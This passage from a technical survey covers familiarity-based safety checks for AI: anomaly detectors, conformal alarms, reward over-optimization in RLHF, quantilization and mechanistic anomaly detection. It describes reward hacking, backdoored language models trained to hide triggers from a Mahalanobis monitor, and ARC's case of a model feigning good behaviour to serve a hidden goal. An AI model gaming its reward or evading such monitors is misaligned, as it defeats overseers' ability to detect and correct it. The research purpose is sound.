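| Detector | Single decisions, known tasks | Single decisions, new tasks | Whole episodes, known tasks | Whole episodes, new tasks |
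|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.986 | 0.859 | 0.775 | 0.719 |
| Progress score | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.851 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.917 |

The Mahalanobis distance was excellent at identifying altered images in tasks it had been fitted to, but did worse on new tasks. It was also weaker on whole episodes, because each episode was scored by its most unusual moment, so one odd but harmless moment could make a normal episode look unfamiliar. The progress score did better on whole episodes, though part of its signal comes from elapsed time. Once an episode has lasted twice as long as expected, V is 1 even if the probe's estimate is zero.

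The probe's estimates also barely changed when the researchers replaced the instruction "put the pear onto the plate" with "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the same images. The robot policy had a similar fault. In all ten test episodes where the instruction named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one. This detector would therefore not flag a robot that fetched the wrong fruit at its usual pace.

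Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe at a later layer, using examples with changed instructions and labeling these examples as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the change, so the hidden states contained information about the mismatch. But its R² on ordinary episodes fell to 0.33, and the detector in the table uses the earlier layer. All the results come from simulations with one family of models.

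### A warning system with a guaranteed miss rate

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) limits how many failures a system will miss by measuring how close a robot is to its past failures. Neither the Mahalanobis distance nor the progress score provides such a limit. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one as soon as it looks unsafe. The system stores the robot's state at that moment, and later raises an alarm if the robot comes within a distance r of any stored state.

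Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing r. Let N be the number of stored failures and ε the share of future failures that the user is willing to miss. For each stored failure, the system computes the distance to the nearest other one. It sorts these N distances and sets r to the k-th smallest, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 30 failures and ε = 0.1, this gives 31 × 0.9 = 27.9, so r is the 28th smallest of the 30 distances. A new failure will then trigger an alarm with probability at least 1 − ε, or 90%.

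To see why, we can add the new failure to the 30 stored ones and compute all 31 nearest-neighbor distances. If all 31 failures come from the same process, the new failure's distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 31. The probability that its rank is 28 or lower is therefore 28/31, or about 90.3%. Adding the new failure cannot lengthen the other 30 distances, so the r computed without it is at least as large as the r computed with it, and the guarantee still holds.

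The guarantee is an average over the sets of failures that someone might collect, so one particular set of 30 may do worse. An alarm that comes only when the person would have stopped the robot still counts as successful. To get earlier warnings, the person has to stop the recorded runs earlier.

### What a poor representation costs

The guarantee holds for any φ that was not trained on the stored failures, even one that gives every state the same features. With such a φ, all distances are zero, so r is zero and every state triggers an alarm. The system misses no failures, but the constant alarms make it useless.

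When a safe state's features are close to those of a stored failure, the system therefore raises a false alarm. With the same overlap, a system that accepts anything close to its safe training examples would accept the failure. The difference comes mainly from how engineers set the threshold. A threshold that keeps 95% of familiar data fixes the rate of false alarms but does not control the rate of missed failures.

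Feldman and colleagues also tested a rule that raises an alarm when the robot is far from all recorded safe states, but they used past failures to set its threshold. This rule also kept the guarantee, but it raised many false alarms because new flights often started far from any recorded safe flight. Their main method subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest failure.

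The researchers tested their method on a simulated drone that uses camera images to fly through a gate. One of them watched 200 flights and stopped 45. They either used one of several methods to reduce each image's 7,500 color values to 400 features or replaced the values with features from CLIP. They repeated the test with 20 random selections of 30 failures and 100 safe flights. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen ε with every representation.

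False alarms did vary, with principal component analysis and a variant of it producing fewer than an autoencoder or CLIP. The first two methods are much simpler than CLIP, but the researchers had fitted them to this drone's own safe flights. With more data, a larger model trained for the task might do better.

### When new failures differ from old ones

The ranking argument fails if future failures come from a different process. Feldman and colleagues measure the change by the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new processes assign to any event. It ranges from 0 for identical processes to 1 for processes with no overlap. The probability of an alarm for a new failure is then at least

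1 − ε − (N/(N + 1)) · (2d − d²)

(The printed theorem has the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof supports this version.)

Suppose a drone's 25 stored failures are all collisions with pillars in one half of a room, and ε is 0.05. If a quarter of its new failures are collisions in the other half, d is at most 0.25, and the guaranteed alarm rate falls from 95% to about 53%. If all the new failures are in the other half, the formula gives no guarantee.

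Feldman and colleagues simulated this case, and the miss rate rose sharply as collisions in the other half became more common. But when a quarter of the stored failures came from that half, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture they tried. The system could handle changes in how often each kind of failure occurred, as long as it had examples of both.

Discarding information can make the guarantee more robust. If φ keeps the drone's position but drops its speed, a change in how fast the drone flies affects the distances only if it also changes where failures occur. By the same reasoning, no φ can increase d. But if speed is what separates safe states from failures, dropping it will cause more false alarms.

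Acting on the warnings can change how a system fails. In another simulation, a drone's planner had no information about the obstacles in a room, and the drone collided in 52% of flights. The researchers then made the planner avoid the region around past failures, which they defined using nine measurements of position, orientation and speed instead of learned features. The drone still collided in 32% of flights, mostly near the corners of obstacles. The guarantee didn't cover these collisions because the planner's paths had changed to avoid the warning region.

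Collisions fell to 14% when the researchers instead used the same warning region to trigger a backup controller. The drone followed its original planner until the planned path entered the region, then switched to the backup, which steered it toward a recorded safe flight. Until the switch, the drone behaved as it had when the researchers collected the failures, so the warnings remained calibrated.

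## What happens when an optimizer searches within the familiar region

When the drone's planner had to avoid the warning region, it found other paths, some of which still led to collisions. A similar problem can arise when an optimizer has to stay inside a familiar region. An optimizer is any process, including reinforcement learning, that searches many candidates for the one with the highest score. It will choose the highest-scoring candidate in the region, even if that candidate is a collision.

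Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital entry on conservative concepts that if developers rely on conservatism to prevent disasters, it must have no loopholes, because a powerful optimizer may find any that exist. He thinks the central idea might be simple enough to have none. But even a simple, narrow concept might include a few dangerous instances, and a search for the best instance by some other criterion could pick one of them.

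Yudkowsky's example is an AI system that learns its goal from pictures of smiling faces. With an ordinary concept of a smile, it might turn all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. A system with a conservative concept and a preference for familiar methods might instead produce smiles only on real people who are feeling pleasure, and only with existing drugs such as heroin. Nobody wanted this plan either, although people, smiles and heroin are all familiar. Yudkowsky considers it closer to the intended goal, but not a solution.

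### How selection multiplies rare errors

Suppose one in a million of the candidates that a familiarity rule accepts is a collision. A system that draws one accepted candidate at random is almost certainly safe. Ten million random draws contain ten collisions on average, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none.

These collisions do no harm unless the system chooses one. If they score no better than other candidates, the best of the ten million is still a collision only one time in a million, but if they always score highest, the search returns one almost every time.

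Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose the scores of ordinary candidates follow a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of collisions follow the same curve centered at 2. Among accepted candidates with score s, the ratio of collisions to ordinary candidates is

10⁻⁶ · exp(2s − 2)

The best of ten million random draws typically scores a little above 5. At a score of 5, about 0.3% of candidates are collisions. An optimizer that improves its candidates step by step might reach a score of 8, where about 55% of candidates are collisions. The risk therefore depends on both how rare collisions are and how far the search raises the score.

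Collisions can score well because the dangerous property is useful for the task. If a system scores burritos by cost and shelf life, a cheap toxic preservative improves both. Collisions can also score well because the scoring model is wrong about them.

### Searching for answers that a reward model likes

The best measurements of this effect come from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

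*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this search continues. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preference labels. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and tracked the larger model's score, which they call the gold score.

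They tried two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to it:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from those of the original language model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain returns to zero when d is 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the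 results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, which delays the decline. Penalizing the KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both with the same bell-shaped distribution, the gold score would keep rising, by an average of one point for every two gained on the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers moving outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. A familiarity constraint is meant to prevent this kind of error.

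Ordinary accuracy tests may not show which reward models are vulnerable to over-optimization. In one set of small reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the one with the highest loss on held-out data didn't suffer from over-optimization, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues, however, found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well.

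Recent work still reports over-optimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because the reward comes from a learned model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a fast decline in a model trained with reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. By the end of training, 141 of 320 test answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the logged KL divergence was only about 0.007, so a limit of 0.01 wouldn't have prevented the early drop in accuracy.

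### Penalizing answers with unfamiliar features

If over-optimization comes from unfamiliar answers, one remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with feature distance. Most reward models compute their score as a weighted sum w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the last layer's features for a prompt and answer x. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the uncertainty of this score as

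U(x) = b √(φ(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(x)), with M = λI + Σ φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the answers in the reward model's training data, I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive constant, and b sets the scale. U resembles a Mahalanobis distance measured from the origin, so it is larger for answers whose features were rarely active in the training data.

The simplest method subtracts U from each answer's reward. AdvPO, the method the researchers prefer, looks for the weights near w that give the model's answers the lowest average reward compared with a set of reference answers, and trains the model to do well under those weights. AdvPO is less cautious than the simplest method because the features of different answers can cancel out. Suppose there are two features, b is 1, and M has 4s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have an uncertainty of 0.71, but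 the average of their features, (1, 0), has an uncertainty of 0.5. Less caution helps the model improve, but one very strange answer in a thousand then barely affects the penalty, which is a serious weakness if a single answer can do irreversible harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO on dialogue and summarization, again using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the gold score eventually fell on both tasks. With AdvPO it stayed high throughout the run, and the uncertainty of the answers remained stable. AdvPO may have prevented over-optimization or only delayed it. The model also stayed close to its starting point in KL divergence, so it may not have moved far enough for the gold score to fall.

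They then trained reward models on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human judges compare the resulting answers. The table shows how often the judges preferred each method; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subtracting U vs. ordinary training | 33.5% to 27.0% | 50.0% to 30.0% |
| AdvPO vs. ordinary training | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75.0% to 18.0% |
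| AdvPO vs. ordinary training with reference answers | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55.0% to 39.0% |

Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries seems to come from the good reference answers. When ordinary training used them too, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 to 16 percentage points.

Neither method can detect an exact collision, because the learned reward and U both depend only on the features. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the error in the learned reward is very likely to be at most U plus a constant. The constant covers the part of the true reward that a weighted sum of the features can't express, which includes any error caused by a collision. They leave the constant out of the penalty because it is the same for every answer.

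### A penalty in compressed features

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the features as well as adding a penalty. Their reward model, InfoRM, learns a compressed representation z that keeps information about which answer people prefer and discards as much of the rest as possible. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives

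reward(x) − γ D(z)

where D(z) is the Mahalanobis distance from z to the average for answers from the language model before reinforcement learning, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

GPT-4 labeled answers as reward hacking if they showed known faults, such as excessive caution, repetition or missing the point of the question. Across four language models, these answers had much larger Mahalanobis distances in InfoRM's features than normal answers did. In a test on one of the models, Euclidean and cosine distances didn't clearly separate the two groups. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers weren't a reliable sign of reward hacking.

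The more important test is to optimize against the distance penalty and check whether reward hacking returns. Without the penalty, InfoRM's results still declined late in training on prompts that test harmlessness. Adding it made training more stable and reduced the share of answers GPT-4 labeled as hacking. For Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with the penalty in 39.2% of harmlessness comparisons and answers from the model trained without it in 16.3%. The difference on helpfulness was small, 28.2% to 24.2%. The distance penalty also beat a KL penalty, by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness and 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness.

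These results are encouraging, but they depend on GPT-4 detecting flaws in the answers. Miao and colleagues also report that, after training with the penalty, few answers were outliers in InfoRM's features. That is weak evidence of safety, because the training directly rewarded small distances, whether or not the answers were collisions.

Compressing the features can help detect unfamiliar answers, even though Yang and colleagues' theorem on domain feature collapse shows that training with a very similar objective discards whatever doesn't help predict the label. The two findings are compatible if the faults GPT-4 looked for affect people's preferences, because the compressed features would then keep information about them. A harmful property that never affected the training preferences could still disappear from the features, like the toxin in the burrito.

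The penalty is also zero for an answer exactly at the average, so that answer counts as the most familiar even if it is far from every training example. If z has 100 independent, normally distributed components, for example, ordinary answers lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 10 from the average. A nearest-neighbor distance would detect an answer at the average that is unlike the training examples, and so would a rule that rejects unusually small Mahalanobis distances as well as unusually large ones.

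### Errors that remain inside the region

A reward model can also be wrong about familiar answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) defined the familiar region by which next words are possible in the reward model's training data, rather than by feature distance. They compared answers produced during reinforcement learning with answers from the initial model. The reward model agreed with a stronger model's preferences for 75.91% of pairs inside the region and 58.10% of pairs outside it.

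Keeping the search inside the region therefore removes many errors, but the reward model was still wrong about nearly a quarter of the pairs there. An optimizer can favor answers that the reward model overrates. Dai and colleagues prove that their idealized method converges on the policy within the region that scores highest under the reward model. The proof covers errors caused by leaving the region, but not the reward model's mistakes inside it.

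An example in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) suggests how an ordinary feature can become a loophole. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model exploited this until its training collapsed. Suppose 2% of the training answers contain an apology. A new answer with an apology is then familiar, even if it is the thousandth in a row. A distance computed separately for each answer doesn't reflect that the share of answers with apologies has risen from 2% to 100%.

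The same study found that the language model's hidden states for a given question and answer changed considerably during training. If engineers used those hidden states to measure familiarity, the stored training examples and the threshold could become outdated as the optimizer worked. The study's remedy is to update the reward model with information from the language model as the language model changes.

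### Searching over codes or over whole designs

Feature distances also matter when engineers use an optimizer to design objects such as molecules. They can train an autoencoder to convert known objects into codes and back, and a second network to predict a useful property from each code. The optimizer then searches near the training codes for the code with the highest predicted value, and the autoencoder's decoder turns that code into a design.

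The danger depends partly on what the optimizer controls. Suppose the code for a screwdriver records its length and handle shape but not the hardness of its steel. Because the decoder was trained on real screwdrivers, it will probably supply a typical hardness. An optimizer that can change only the code cannot select softer steel.

If the optimizer instead searches over complete designs and uses the code only to check familiarity, it can make the steel arbitrarily soft without changing the code, and it will if soft steel is cheaper. Russell's observation about variables drifting to extreme values therefore applies to this search but not to the first, where the optimizer doesn't control the hardness.

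Taylor and colleagues warn that strange objects can match the training data in an autoencoder's features, and this problem is also more serious for the second kind of search. The first kind can still fail if the predicted value is wrong, or if a code between training examples decodes to something impossible. It also loses its protection if engineers train the decoder to produce higher-scoring designs. RLHF resembles this last case because it changes the language model that writes the answers.

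### Meeting a flaw or aiming at it

Sabour and colleagues deliberately altered photographs to match the features of other photographs. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't search for such matches directly. Instead, a language model happens to write an answer that the reward model scores too highly, and training makes similar answers more likely.

Gao and colleagues distinguish this from adversarial behavior, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy. They didn't expect any in their experiments because their GPT-3 models weren't capable enough. They thought it plausible that later systems would be, and warned that their formulas might then break down.

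Collisions are rare, which gives some protection against an optimizer that finds them only by chance. In best-of-n sampling, the chance of choosing a collision is at most n times the fraction of the language model's answers that are collisions. With one collision per million answers, the bound is 0.1% for n = 1,000 and 6% for n = 60,000. The falling gold scores therefore probably came from flaws much more common than one in a million.

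An optimizer that has information about a flaw can produce a collision on its first attempt, however rare collisions are among random answers. Taylor and colleagues argue that a safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system hasn't discovered something it could discover. A familiarity rule with a known type of collision fails that standard.

### Choosing at random from the best candidates

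One reply to the loophole argument is to search less hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a system could accept any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues describe a flaw in this approach that Bostrom acknowledges. If the goal is to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan may well count as good enough.

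Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, makes the choice random. The designers pick a base distribution P over possible actions. The system ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to its probability under P. Each action in this group becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. For any cost c that is never negative,

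expected cost under quantilization ≤ (expected cost under P) / q

With q = 0.01, a collision rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in ten thousand. In the earlier example of ten million draws, the top 1% contains 100,000 candidates. Even if all ten collisions are among them, a random choice from that group has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a collision. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise this limit, but it can make the highest-scoring candidate more dangerous.

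This protection reduces performance. In the bell-curve example, a random candidate from the top 1% scores about 2.7 on average, while the best of ten million scores a little above 5. The risk of a collision also grows with repeated use. If each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a collision, 10,000 independent choices have about a 63% chance of including at least one.

According to Taylor and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding a suitable base distribution. A random action from it must be safe, and a random action from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. If only one action in a billion solves the task, q has to be about one in a billion, and the bound then allows a collision every time. The method also assumes that no optimizer has already shaped the base distribution around a flaw, so answers from a language model that has learned to exploit its reward model would be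 a poor choice.

### User checks and suspiciously good candidates

Yudkowsky suggests two further safeguards. In the first, the system flags unusual steps in a plan and asks a person to check them. For example, it would have to ask before making a burrito with a nanomachine instead of buying ingredients and cooking them.

This assumes that the familiarity measure detects whatever is wrong with the step. A collision scores as familiar, so the system doesn't flag it. A person could check every final choice instead, but would still miss a toxin that isn't visible. Elsewhere in their survey, Taylor and colleagues consider a system that writes stories and might plagiarize. Its overseer could, as Christiano suggested, require a list of the works each story draws on. But Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows what kind of report would also reveal an offense the overseer hadn't thought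 of.

Under the second safeguard, the system would classify a candidate as exceptional, and therefore not conservative, if it were the only otherwise conservative candidate with a special property the optimizer was looking for. For example, if one burrito recipe among millions of familiar ones cost a tenth as much as any other, the system would reject it.

Yudkowsky notes that such a rule could run into strange self-reference problems, since any event the system plans is special in that the system planned it. A simpler problem is that, barring ties, some candidate always has the highest score, so the rule needs a minimum lead over the runner-up, and any minimum will also exclude real breakthroughs.

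The rule also relies on loopholes being isolated. If the cheap recipe contains a toxin that the features omit, slight changes to its seasoning may give hundreds of equally cheap and poisonous recipes, so none of them is unique. Xu and colleagues' calculation suggests that image networks have this problem, because most tiny changes to any ordinary image leave the late features nearly the same. An optimizer that finds one collision in such a network will usually find many more close by.

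## Ways to define familiarity without a feature distance

A familiarity rule fails on collisions when it depends on an input only through φ(x). Researchers have proposed defining familiarity instead by agreement among hypotheses, the causes of what a system observes, the mechanisms inside a network, or the probabilities of actions. These definitions help with collisions only if they don't also depend on the input solely through φ(x), even indirectly.

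### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a system keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far, answers only when all those hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the idea with an often-told story about a network that the US Army built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In the story, all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognize brightness.

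Suppose a KWIK learner has two hypotheses. One classifies a photograph as Soviet if the tank has a Soviet design, and the other does so if the picture is bright. Both fit all the training photographs, and both give the same answer for a new bright photograph of a Soviet tank, so the learner gives that answer. They give different answers for a bright photograph of an American tank, so the learner requests a label from a person. The label eliminates the brightness hypothesis, and the learner never has to request another. A feature distance in a network that recorded only brightness would have placed this photograph among the Soviet tanks.

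With N hypotheses and correct labels, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most N − 1 questions. If the correct hypothesis is among the N, the learner never gives a wrong answer. Both guarantees hold however the inputs are chosen, even by an optimizer searching for loopholes. Conformal prediction needs old and new cases to come from the same process, and even then it misses a set share of failures. Taylor and colleagues consider a 95% guarantee insufficient when a single error could be very harmful.

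The cases included in every hypothesis that fits the teacher's answers form a conservative concept. In Arbital's number example, three such hypotheses are "odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19". All three include the seven primes from 3 to 19, but only the first two include 9, so the learner would ask about 9. If the designer adds the hypothesis "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", the learner also has to ask about 7. If the designer allows every possible set of numbers, the learner has to ask about every number that the teacher hasn't labeled.

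A useful set of hypotheses therefore has to be limited. In their 2016 survey, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for cases far simpler than neural networks, such as small finite sets of hypotheses or linear hypotheses in a few dimensions.

The guarantee also requires realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is correct. Suppose the only hypotheses for a safe burrito are "has a standard shape" and "has a standard filling". A poisoned burrito can satisfy both, in which case the learner accepts it without asking for a label. Agnostic KWIK learning can handle some cases where no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses.

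Adding the hypothesis "contains no toxin" helps only if the input records whether a toxin is present. Each hypothesis is a function from a description of a case to an answer, so the designer must choose the form of that description before learning begins. If the description is a photograph, no hypothesis can distinguish two burritos that look the same. If it is text, which may seem better for moral judgments, an autonomous system would first have to translate its own model of the situation into words. No hypothesis could then use information the translation left out, just as a feature distance can't reflect anything φ omits.

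For large networks, engineers can approximate KWIK learning with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that answers only when its members agree. If five networks each miss 10% of dangerous inputs independently, all five miss only one dangerous input in 100,000. But if all five miss the same 2% of dangerous inputs, the ensemble misses at least 2%, and adding networks that also miss those inputs would not lower that minimum.

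Related networks share some weaknesses, as Song and colleagues found with their text collisions. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found a similar pattern among methods for detecting unusual behavior. Across tasks and network layers, the success of the Mahalanobis distance was closely correlated with the success of two other methods. The correlation was 0.97 for one that compares how densely the data are packed around neighboring points, and 0.99 for one that counts newly active features. Detectors built on the same internal numbers tended to fail on the same tasks, though these correlations don't show that they failed on the same inputs.

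### Drawing the boundary around causes

Two burritos can produce identical camera images even though only one is poisonous. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the conservative boundary around the system's model of what caused its sensory data, instead of around the data. If the system makes the burrito itself, its plan also specifies the ingredients. For example, if none of the training burritos contained a preservative, a narrow concept defined over ingredients could exclude a burrito with a toxic preservative, even if it doesn't show in the image and nobody listed it as a negative example.

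The same idea applies to plans. In an example from Arbital, a system observes human players running around in a computer game and then has to move a box to the end of a room. The system can fly, but a conservative plan moves the box along the ground, as a human player would. Flying would put the box in the same place, so checking only the result wouldn't distinguish the two plans.

This proposal depends on the system's model of the world. If the model assigns the same state to a poisoned burrito and a harmless one, every rule defined over those states gives both the same result, by the same proof as for φ. Training a model only to predict camera images does not push it to represent a toxin that never affects those images. The simulated sandwich example shows that predicting all future observations may not be enough either.

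Training on a wider range of consequences would help. If a model also has to predict whether people fall ill after eating, representing toxins would improve its predictions, provided its data include cases of food poisoning. It could still omit a slow poison whose effects appear only after the data end. Even if the model represents every relevant cause, the learner still has to determine which differences in those causes matter. A burrito from a new supplier has different causes from the training burritos, but the difference usually doesn't matter.

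A separate judge might supply a missing cause. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked how a machine that rates burritos would deal with poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano replied that this depends on how much more powerful the judge must be than the producer. If the judge rates only 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the producer does and increase total computation by only half. He thought a modestly more powerful judge would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain.

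Such ratings could train the producer to avoid poison. They are a weak safeguard against a single irreversible failure, because the judge would check any particular poisoned burrito only 1% of the time. The judge also needs a way to detect the toxin, so its own model must include the missing cause or be able to discover it.

### Asking whether the reasons are familiar

A world model may represent a toxin without anyone being able to tell which of its internal numbers do so. Christiano later proposed a test that doesn't require finding those numbers. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the test. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has learned but doesn't include in its output.

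In ARC's example, a model predicts what several cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In all the training cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and its image stays the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames, the predicted images don't change, but they now match only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. ARC proposes finding the explanation inside the model for its predictions in the training cases, and raising an alarm when a new prediction has a different explanation.

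This differs from ordinary outlier detection because it concerns how the model processes an input rather than how unusual the input is. A model can process a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking input in a new way.

A model may predict that the diamond will appear safe for many reasons, and the designers may not know which are bad. Suppose three reasons account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the training predictions, and the designers are confident that tampering accounts for at most 1%. Then only the third reason could be tampering, so ARC's method would accept a new prediction that depends on either of the first two and flag one that depends on the third, even though the third may be harmless.

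New but useful behavior is harder to handle. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, the method may flag a clever defense against a robber as readily as it flags tampering. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defense succeeds, both readings have the same explanation, that the diamond is in place, whereas a thief has to fake each reading. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is, and it acknowledged that finding explanations for large models might be impossible.

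ARC also hopes to catch a model that behaves well in training only because that serves some hidden goal, and then acts against its operators. If we describe the model's reasons broadly, they are the same in both cases, because it is doing what serves its goal. The test therefore has to detect a more detailed difference.

The test also wouldn't reveal a difference that the model never learned to detect. If a network classifies burritos only by shape and filling, it accepts a poisoned burrito for the same reasons it accepts a safe one, so the test wouldn't flag it.

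To apply the idea, engineers need a way to divide a network into mechanisms. According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current methods identify which learned features are active on an input, but the mechanisms are in the network's parameters. The way engineers divide the network could also hide differences, just as a choice of φ can.

Johnston and colleagues tested the idea on language models that they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob". The detectors learned from easy "Alice" questions and then had to distinguish "Alice" from "Bob" on harder questions with new names. Detectors using the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were perfect on addition.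 On judging the sentiment of a text, the average detector was near chance for both models, although both had learned the faulty rule.

Many of these detectors still measured distances between internal features. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, from Johnston and Belrose's group, reports that detection worked well where the average features of "Alice" and "Bob" prompts were far apart. Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the network contributed to an answer. Detectors based on these estimates did worse overall than feature-based ones, but they sometimes scored modestly above chance where the others failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

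In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how each change affects the network's loss on a new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the network uses the same mechanisms for the new input as for the trusted examples, their losses should rise and fall together.

Suppose four changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted example by 1, −1, 2 and −2. If they alter the loss on a new input by 2, −2, 4 and −4, the correlation is 1, and the input looks familiar. If they instead alter the loss on the new input by 1, 1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the input looks anomalous.

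The main tests used backdoored models, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input. The table shows AUROCs for the language model Gemma 2 2B with three kinds of backdoor. For the last kind, the researchers also trained the model to hide the trigger's effect on its features from a Mahalanobis detector.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four feature-based detectors | Correlation with trusted examples |
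|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed phrase | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fact the model must infer from context | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, hidden from the Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are the best results so far for familiarity of mechanism, and they show that a method without feature distances can succeed where feature distances fail. But the last backdoored model was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so the new method's perfect score on it doesn't show that the method would withstand training aimed at evading it. Keenan and colleagues' theoretical argument also assumes that the abnormal mechanism is largely separate from the normal ones. A harmful behavior that reused the normal mechanisms could respond to the weight changes just as the trusted examples do.

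In principle, changing the weights can reveal differences that the features omit. Suppose a network multiplies the toxin level by a weight of zero. A poisoned burrito and a harmless one then have the same features, but a small change to that weight changes only the poisoned one's features. This works only if the toxin level is part of the input. Keenan and colleagues found that adversarial images grouped separately from normal ones, but they had built those images to produce a wrong label, not to match another image's features.

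The results were mixed on ordinary unfamiliar images. When the method scored each image separately, it didn't beat the best existing detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its AUROC was 0.865 for similar-looking unfamiliar images, compared with 0.906 for nearest neighbors. A second version, which also compares the test images with one another, narrowly beat the existing detectors on very different images (0.939, compared with 0.930 for nearest neighbors) but not on similar-looking ones. The method also takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the feature-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using their method to check the inputs it flags. This saves time but misses any collision that the faster detector accepts.

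The method also needs examples that the network processes in a trustworthy way, which is harder to check than whether its answers are right. In one image test, adding the backdoor trigger to 5% of the trusted examples lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

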